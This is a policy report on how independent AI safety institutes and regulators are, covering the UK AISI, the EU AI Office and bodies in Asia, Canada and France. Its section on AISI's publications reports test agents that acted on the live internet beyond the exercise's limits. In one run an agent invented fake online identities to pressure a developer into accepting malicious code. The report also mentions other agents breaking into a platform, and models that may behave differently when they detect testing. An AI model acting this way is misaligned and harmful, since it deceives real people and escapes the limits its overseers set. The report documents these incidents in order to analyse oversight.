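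The sharpest public challenge over staff ties concerned a different body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its chair, Matt Clifford, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser and helped organise the Bletchley Park summit. In 2026 he took a job at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in a letter to Narayan, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She described the job as a global lobbying role and called holding both positions "a clear conflict of interest", because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI.

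Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before it agreed to the arrangement, and how it would keep Anthropic from learning valuable commercial secrets that ARIA holds. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal, where a person steps out of decisions that affect their other employer. She wanted a reply by 18 September.

Recusal works well for an occasional conflict, such as a grant application from Anthropic, but not for one that covers much of the job. A chair who left the room whenever AI came up would miss many of the agency's main decisions. In Clifford's defence, the chair of such an agency does not normally choose individual projects, and a ban on outside work would rule out many people who understand the technology. But he could still learn about unpublished research and talk easily to ministers, which would both help Anthropic.

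Clifford has no formal role at AISI, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to work with ARIA, which he chairs, on ways to verify what AI agents are doing. If AISI did, the chair of its research partner would be working for a company whose models AISI tests.

### Company money and the biosecurity laboratory

AISI does not charge for its tests, and the Google DeepMind memorandum creates no financial commitments. Companies do, however, help fund the institute's wider work. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £27 million that AISI runs, and Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support the fund. The money goes to outside researchers, so AISI's testers would not lose their jobs if a donor withdrew.

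The national AI biosecurity laboratory is a much larger case. The British government promised it £100 million in October 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged up to £200 million. If both companies pay in full, on top of the government's money, they will provide two thirds of the total and more than three times AISI's regular yearly budget.

Safety institutes have good reasons to want money from the companies whose models they test. A written test can show that a model can describe how to grow a pathogen, but only an experiment with people in a laboratory can show whether the model helps a beginner succeed. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and the companies whose models create the risk can afford them. Without that money, an institute might have a smaller laboratory.

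The risk of donor influence depends on what the laboratory studies. OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to want a particular result from research into detecting outbreaks faster. They have a great deal at stake if the laboratory measures whether their models help people make biological weapons, because a bad result could delay a release or lead to new laws. Scientists could please a donor without falsifying anything, by studying older models or choosing tasks that a beginner would fail with any amount of help.

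The words "up to" are also a concern, because if the companies pay in stages and can stop, the laboratory's managers will be thinking about the next payment whenever they publish. A binding commitment to pay the whole sum at the start would remove most of that pressure. The government could also publish the terms of the gifts, keep company staff off the committee that chooses experiments, and use only public money to test the donors' own models. A third of the funding should be enough for those tests, and public funding would keep this most sensitive work going if a donor left.

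### Reliance on goodwill

Because access to models depends on the companies' goodwill, an institute's staff may soften a report without being asked. This form of capture is the hardest to detect because it involves no payment or job offer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has known for years about the tension between keeping access and staying independent. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published under its old name, discusses how evaluators can stay independent while working constructively with developers.

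The AI Security Institute has since begun working more closely with Google DeepMind. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a research agreement to share data and ideas and publish together. The two organisations plan to study AI's effect on the economy and whether people can catch a misbehaving model by monitoring the reasoning it writes before it answers.

Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI could still test its partner's models objectively. William Isaac, a director at Google DeepMind, did not answer directly. He said the research was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI, addressed future questions rather than current models, and would be open for anyone to review. Publication helps readers judge the joint papers, but they cannot judge a test of Gemini that AISI keeps confidential. Using separate teams for joint research and model testing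 would be a better safeguard, because nobody would then judge a model built by their co-authors.

Companies may also be able to choose between testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. If a developer can pick the tester that writes the mildest reports, the strictest tester may be the first to lose access to its models.

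AISI has some bargaining power. Developers cite its tests when they release models, and a well-known company that suddenly stopped working with it would face awkward questions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls on governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release, so OpenAI would look bad if it withdrew from AISI soon afterwards.

### What AISI has published about the companies' models

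A captured institute would tend to publish results that developers liked, or had already announced themselves. AISI's record in 2026 is better than that.

| Publication in 2026 | Main finding | Value as evidence of independence |
|---|---|---|
| July, with CAISI | Safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 failed to stop attempts at hacking | Low: AISI does not need a Chinese developer's permission to test an open model |
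| 4 August | Agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models acted against real people during an AISI test | Fairly high, though AISI also had to explain its own accident |
| 28 September | GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models | High: unwelcome to a company whose cooperation AISI needs |
| 23 October | Further study of the August incident, which differs from Anthropic's account on one important point | High |
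| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network | Low: OpenAI had already given both models its top cyber rating |

The August incident began in a routine exercise that required models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They reviewed 122 runs and found 10 in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Of the 19 such actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In one run Mythos 5 invented several people online to pressure a real software developer into accepting malicious code. The developer did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

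AISI admitted that it had partly enabled this by leaving internet access on and the companies' cyber filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. It also reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs.

Anthropic released that assessment on the same day as AISI's second report, so the two organisations evidently coordinated their timing. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. The answer affects how far anyone should trust Anthropic's latest models.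 An institute afraid of losing access would have been tempted to settle the disagreement in private.

The report of 1 December is impressive as a test but weak evidence about capture, because AISI was confirming what OpenAI had already told the public. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9. That sounds damaging for OpenAI, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had announced on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the company gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. Some customers may even prefer a model that is good at hacking, since a model that can find a flaw can also help to fix it.

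The lack of human defenders and the setup error could make the models look more dangerous than they would be in practice, so AISI was not hiding a problem for OpenAI. But OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the test could not show whether they work, and a safeguard failure would have embarrassed the company far more. All three models compared were also OpenAI's. AISI says it expects to test other developers' frontier models in future, and until it does, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous.

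AISI's published reports criticise the companies it depends on, which rules out the crudest kind of capture. But the reports can't settle the wider question of capture, because outsiders don't know what AISI has left out. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models and described only some of them in public. Developers may have fixed the rest before release, which would be a good reason not to publish them, or some may still exist.

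### A legal right of access

AISI would depend less on developers' goodwill if the law required them to give it access to their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has identified the lack of a legal right of access as a gap. In her September letter, Onwurah asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Jones reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed a private member's bill that would ban anyone in Britain from building superintelligent AI. The bill would also require ministers to monitor and limit technologies that might lead to superintelligence. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support, and a ban on superintelligence is a far bigger step than a right to test models.

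A simpler act could make access for AISI a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. This could secure access from a developer that wanted British customers but found testing inconvenient, though it would not have done so for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. Parliament also could not make an American company ignore American export controls. A company that could not comply with both countries' laws would probably keep the model out of Britain.

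Only an agreement between the British and American governments could protect AISI from the White House. It could give American officials a fixed period, say two weeks, to review a model, after which the developer could share it with AISI. The two governments agreed in 2024 to test models jointly, but that agreement did not prevent the September request.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy. Their bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without taking part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait perhaps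 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase can also describe companies that ask for rules because the rules will hurt their rivals. Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and its staff know enough about testing to shape the details of any law.

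Sacks's charge should be taken seriously, but the plan would also burden Anthropic. Officials could stop its training runs, and the waiting period would slow the leading developers most. Whether the law helped Anthropic would depend on which companies it covered and who wrote the tests. Legislators could exempt companies that train only smaller models, and have CAISI write the tests without giving any developer a veto. Compulsory testing would also reduce the more familiar kind of capture, because CAISI would no longer have to please a company to see its models. Sacks's objection is therefore a better reason to draft the law carefully than to keep access voluntary.

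Placing evaluators inside the companies would put their independence at risk, because people who share an office with the engineers they judge tend to become their friends. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its inspectors to a different power plant after at most seven years. AI evaluators would need to move sooner, because staff and methods change much faster at a frontier developer than at a reactor.

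European Union law already gives the AI Office some powers of access. Neither Britain nor the United States had a comparable law in early December 2026.

### Rules on jobs, money and publication

A right of access would not stop an institute's managers from hoping for a job at Anthropic. American law already makes it a crime for federal officials to work on matters that affect their own financial interests, including shares in an AI company. Britain relies mostly on civil service rules, which require senior officials to get approval for many outside jobs they take within two years of leaving. AISI could also publish a register of its senior staff's former employers and the shares they still hold, and keep new recruits from working on their former company's models for a year or two.

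Stricter rules, such as a two-year ban on joining any AI company, would deter some of AISI's best applicants, who would already be accepting lower pay to work for the government. A long ban makes more sense for the few people who decide what to publish. Testers could join a company sooner if they did not work on its models while discussing a job with it.

Company money is easier to manage when several companies pay into a common pool and none of them decides how to spend it. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has worked this way since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each provide about half of its core funding, and an independent board oversees its research on air pollution. In 2000 the institute confirmed the results of a Harvard study that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, even though industry groups had attacked the study. The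 British biosecurity laboratory could copy this design, but with only two companies paying, each would have more influence over the laboratory than any one carmaker has over the institute.

The largest gap in the evidence is what happens to findings that developers dislike, and a guaranteed right to publish would address it. Security researchers already have a workable process. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a problem, then publishes whether or not it is fixed. AISI could let developers delay a report for a similar period, but not block it. During that time, the developer could correct errors and add a reply, and AISI could remove details that would still help an attacker.

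AISI could ask for a clause giving it the right to publish in its next memorandum with a developer, without waiting for Parliament, but a developer that disliked the clause could respond by sharing less. The right to publish would therefore be safest alongside a legal right of access. The clause would also bind only the company, so ministers could still tell AISI not to publish.

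## Other designs: the European Union, Asia, Canada and France

The European Union already has the legal right of access that British MPs want for AISI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models and fine developers that break the rules. Its AI Office does this work from inside the Commission, so it has far more power over companies than AISI or CAISI but little more protection from politicians. Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada, India, France and China have chosen other designs, from an institute hosted by a university to a loose network of laboratories, and none of their institutes can compel a developer to act.

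### An enforcer inside the European Commission

The European Commission set up the AI Office before the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, had passed. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the Office in DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy, and under that department's annual management plan. The Office's first officials came from elsewhere in the department, and its operating money came from an existing EU technology programme. The decision also tasks the Office with speeding up the development and use of trustworthy AI to make Europe more competitive. An official who finds a serious fault in a European company's model therefore works for an office that is also supposed to help such companies grow.

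The AI Act sets out the Office's duties in law but does not make the Office a separate body. The definition that accompanies *Article 92* describes the "AI Office" as a function of the Commission, and every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission could reorganise the Office without changing the law, though it could not drop the duties. The Commission, whose members are politicians nominated by national governments, also decides on fines. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a study of how regulators learn under the act, calls the Office a "quasi-agency" because it has some freedom in its daily work but no formal independence.

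In June 2023, the European Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a position, set out in its *Artificial Intelligence Act*, that would have made the AI Office an independent EU body accountable to Parliament and the member states. The Office would have had its own legal personality and a management board, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. It would mostly have advised national regulators, settled their disputes and coordinated their investigations. The final law gave the Office much more power over companies than MEPs had proposed, but made it much less independent of politicians.

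The Commission chooses the Office's leaders. *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (Agence Europe, 2024) reported that the first head, Lucilla Sioli, was already the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, and that the Office still lacked a head of the AI safety unit and a chief scientific adviser. The safety post stayed vacant until December 2025, when the Office still had no scientific adviser, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The unit that matters most for testing frontier developers' models therefore had no permanent head for about a year and a half, during which the EU's rules for those developers took effect.

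### What the Office can demand, and when

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the Office can use in sequence. First, it can require a developer to hand over technical documents and other information about a model. If that isn't enough, or if the AI Act's Scientific Panel warns of a serious risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. Finally, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or take it off the market.

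The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion. The Commission can also accept a developer's promise to fix a problem and make the promise legally binding. Google DeepMind's memorandum with the British government is not legally binding.

The Scientific Panel gives outsiders some influence over the Office. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel has 60 independent experts and first met shortly before enforcement began. By then the Office had also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, and opened a confidential whistleblower channel that a developer's staff can use to report dangers the company left out of its documents.

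In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, but kept August 2026 as the start of enforcement against model developers. The later dates below come from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

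| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain harmful uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; most rules on labelling AI content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems |
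| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The answers on outside testers could show the Commission how much access bodies like AISI get, which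 the companies' published agreements leave vague.

In October the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's accidents, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

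By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet fined either company, ordered changes to a model or forced a developer to submit to a test.

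Any investigation will face a legal problem, because the AI Act exempts research and both accidents happened during testing. The Commission could reply that developers must assess the risks of their internal research, and people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the accidents might count as a failure to do so. Legal experts have questioned whether the act applies to internal research. If the courts agree with them, the EU will have only weak powers over a model that escapes from a laboratory before it goes on sale, despite its strong powers over models already on the market.

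European Commission guidance calls technical talks with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the Office's compulsory powers for cases where talks fail. This is a reasonable way to get quick answers from willing companies, but outsiders can't easily tell whether private talks succeeded or the regulator backed down. The Office also does not appear to have published a test of a named frontier model comparable to AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

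The Office may be too small to use its powers often. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), it had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. AISI has more technical staff than those two teams combined, but it has no law to enforce. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office in the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, which is more than its entire current staff.

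Those numbers matter because much of the act relies on developers' own reports. According to Uuk's summary of their open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other groups made this point and asked for more capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. The Office also needs staff with enough time to use its legal right to examine models.

### Whether to move enforcement to an independent agency

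The Commission enforces the AI Act against mostly American companies while it negotiates with the American government over trade and security. Zenner and Koomen (2026) argue in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* that this conflict has already distorted the enforcement of other digital laws. In 2025 the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta after US tariff threats. They write that in early 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally ordered a delay to a fine against Google that officials had already prepared.

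Pressure does not always sway the Commission, however. Soares reports that by the end of July it had announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for digital markets, and that President Trump warned the EU it would pay "a very big price." The Commission was also willing to question OpenAI and Anthropic soon afterwards. Its record shows a risk of political interference, but the AI Act is too new to tell whether that risk has affected the Act's enforcement.

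*The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, adds that political enforcement could be too harsh as well as too lenient, because the Commission might punish foreign companies in the hope of helping European ones. An independent agency would reduce both risks. It would also make foreign threats less useful, because the politicians under threat could not call off an investigation. Bruegel's example is Britain's Ofcom, whose investigation of X drew an American threat in January 2026 even though British ministers had no control over the investigation. This reasoning applies only to threats meant to change a particular decision. An American president who wanted the EU to repeal the law could still impose tariffs, since legislators could give in.

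Bruegel nevertheless opposes an agency for the AI Act for now. Its economists think the law is changing too fast, and that the people who enforce it should stay close to those who redraft it. The Omnibus supports their argument, since it postponed large parts of the act before they had taken effect. But the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring changed most, while those for frontier developers kept their timetable, so the argument is weaker for the work that resembles a safety institute's.

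Zenner and Koomen want to start sooner, by turning the existing European Health and Digital Executive Agency into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period. The new agency would have power over both large platforms and general-purpose models. Reusing a body would be faster and cheaper than creating one. But the Commission normally supervises EU executive agencies and appoints their directors, so the reform would have to end both arrangements to make the agency independent.

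EU law limits how far any such reform can go. Under the 1958 *Meroni* court ruling, the Commission may delegate clearly defined executive tasks but not broad policy choices. A 2014 ruling allowed agencies more discretion within precise limits. Bruegel thinks the AI Act would fit these limits better than the EU's digital competition law because it works largely like a product safety rule. But deciding whether a developer has done enough to prevent loss of control involves a lot of judgement, much more than measuring what a model can do.

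The EU could therefore separate testing from enforcement. An independent agency could test models and publish the results, while the Commission kept the power to fine companies or withdraw a model. A commissioner who wanted to spare a developer would then have to do so despite published evidence. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which the EU created in 2024, shows that an EU agency can have strong safeguards for its independence. Its chair can be removed only for serious misconduct or incapacity, and it charges fees to the financial companies it supervises.

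That authority will need about four years to become fully operational. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider in 2029 whether the EU needs an agency to enforce the Act. If the EU waits for that review and the agency also takes about four years to set up, it would be unlikely to be operational before 2033.

### Hosts outside the ministry

The other seven bodies depend on voluntary cooperation. Their legal forms differ more than their powers do.

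| Body | Legal basis | Host | Who chooses the head | Power over companies | A documented result or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Government designation, 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | The university | None | Led a 2025 joint test in ten languages |
| Japan | Government decision, 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | The government, through the host | None | Published testing guides in 2024 |
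| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | The host institute | None itself; the science ministry can inspect and fine | Took part in 2025 joint tests of AI agents |
| Canada | Government decision, 2024 | Industry ministry | The ministry | None | A bill to regulate AI lapsed in January 2025 |
| India | Government programme, 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | The ministry, through the mission | None | The mission funded 13 safety projects in 2024 and 2025 |
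| France | Government decision, 2025 | None; two state bodies steer it | No separate head | None | Took part in 2025 joint tests of AI agents |
| China | No published statute | A network of universities and laboratories | Not clear from its public documents | None | A member laboratory published risk tests in 2025 |

Singapore's institute has the most academic setting. The government gave the role to Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre, led by Professor Lam Kwok Yan. Professors are used to publishing and don't need a minister to approve each paper. In 2025 the institute led an exercise in which members of the international network tested two open-weight models in ten languages. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, a gap that a European or American institute might not have looked for. Automated graders also missed problems that human speakers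 noticed.

But the university's independence has limits. The education minister appoints its trustees, and government agencies funded the centre. The institute also has no right to see closed models. Academic freedom protects what its researchers write about the models they can get, which are often ones anyone can download.

South Korea is the only one of the seven whose AI law provides for a safety institute. The AI Basic Act lets the science minister run one but does not require it. The institute had already opened in 2024 inside a state-funded research centre, with Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security, as its first director. Developers that train models using at least 10²⁶ computing operations must assess and reduce risks and report the results to the ministry. The ministry can investigate breaches, and the institute supplies the expertise.

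The maximum fine under the Korean act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That sum would be negligible for a frontier developer. The organisation that hosts the institute also develops AI, so the institute's staff work for an employer with an interest in the success of Korean technology.

### Coordination across government

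Japan's institute is a joint project of about a dozen ministries and agencies, with a secretariat in an agency under the economy ministry. Its first head, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan. Because so many departments share the institute, no single minister could easily redirect it, but it might also need all of them to agree before publishing a report that one of them disliked. Its best-known early publications were uncontroversial, general guides to evaluating AI and to finding models' weaknesses by attacking them.

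Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it contains no fines. The act gave Japan two of the signs of a policy field, a law and a responsible committee, without giving its AI safety institute a right to examine models.

Canada's industry ministry runs the country's AI safety institute and sets its priorities, while CIFAR, an independent research charity, chooses and funds much of the academic research. Professors Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot were the first directors of CIFAR's programme. The National Research Council carries out projects for the government. This arrangement makes the choice of research topics more independent than the advice to ministers, because the office that turns findings into advice is inside the ministry.

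The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act could have added powers, but it lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation. An advantage of the Canadian design is that CIFAR's researchers could continue to study the risks whatever he thought, although they could not make him act on what they found.

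India spreads its work across universities and institutes that apply for projects under a national AI programme. Eight projects won funding in 2024, before the government announced the safety institute, and five more in 2025. They covered subjects such as bias, deepfake detection and ways to make a model forget data. This design lets many teams pursue different ideas, but the IT ministry, which also promotes Indian AI, decides which proposals to fund. No central team has published a series of frontier model tests like AISI's.

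INESIA, the French institute, connects four existing bodies: the national cyber security agency, the computer science institute Inria, the state measurement laboratory and a government unit that studies digital platforms. The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry's business directorate steer it. By using existing bodies, France gained experienced staff at once and avoided a long argument about a new agency. If ministers lose interest, the four bodies can continue their own work, but INESIA would be easy to abandon because it is not a separate legal entity.

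The business directorate also exists to help French companies, one of which is Mistral, France's most prominent AI developer. In late 2023 the French government opposed strict EU rules for foundation models, partly because it feared they would hold back companies like Mistral. Whether INESIA would publish a harsh report on Mistral would therefore be a good test of its independence.

### China's network

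The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared publicly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. On its English-language website, it describes itself as the Chinese equivalent of other countries' safety institutes, working on research, exchange and international cooperation. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The website has no information on who could dismiss the association's leaders or stop a member from publishing.

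The network's members are not independent of the state. Tsinghua is a public university, the Shanghai city government backs the laboratory, and the academy belongs to the industry ministry. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest studied the network in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They found that well-connected experts had formed it with government support, and that its main role so far had been to represent China in international discussions. It seems to be neither an ordinary ministry office nor a private club, and its name gives little indication of how much new testing it does.

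The network has no power over companies. That power belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which since 2023 has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch. These checks deal heavily with political content as well as safety. The network's public documents do not show whether the regulator uses research by network members when deciding on a model.

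Some members are also close to the industry. The Shanghai laboratory builds its own Intern models, and the industry ministry's academy helps run an alliance through which 17 Chinese companies made safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for risks such as cyber attacks, biological misuse and manipulation. It concluded that none of the models had crossed its most serious thresholds, although many were in a middle zone requiring stronger safeguards. The results are useful public evidence, but the laboratory is itself a developer and would have to follow any strict rules that resulted from the tests.

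### Whether any design has produced more independence

Legal power has made the AI Office less dependent on companies' goodwill. OpenAI could stop working with AISI, but it cannot lawfully ignore a binding request from the Commission if it wants to sell models in Europe. The same power gives politicians more reason to interfere, because a commissioner could drop a fine against an American company as part of a deal. South Korea's law has had less of both effects, since its fines are small and its institute cannot impose them.

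An academic host seems to protect the independence of research more than that of testing. Researchers in Singapore and at CIFAR can choose subjects that a ministry might neglect, and their careers don't depend on pleasing a minister. But when they test models, they see only what developers share.

Networks have produced the least evidence. A minister would find it hard to silence every laboratory in India's or France's network at once, but could stop asking them for advice. It is also hard to tell which member is responsible for a task. If INESIA never examines Mistral, each member can reasonably assume that another was supposed to do it.

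The clearest sign of independence would be a critical report on a model that the institute's own government wants to succeed. Singapore has come close, though through its media and technology regulator rather than the university institute. In late 2024 the regulator invited testers from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, including SEA-LION, which Singapore's government funds, and it published the results.

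None of these bodies appears to have published unwelcome findings about American developers to the extent that AISI has, even though AISI has no statutory basis and sits in a government department. AISI's larger technical staff and better access to models probably explain more of the difference than its legal form does. A small institute in Singapore might be just as frank if developers gave it the same access.

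No outside body appears to have evaluated how independent the Singaporean, Japanese, South Korean, Canadian, Indian or French institutes are in practice. The Carnegie study covers the Chinese network's origins and role, but not how members settle a dispute with the state, which could not be observed. Scholars have examined the AI Office's structure more closely, though they have only four months of enforcement to judge. If the Commission opens its investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and publishes both its testers' findings and the commissioners' decisions, outsiders will be able to compare the two.
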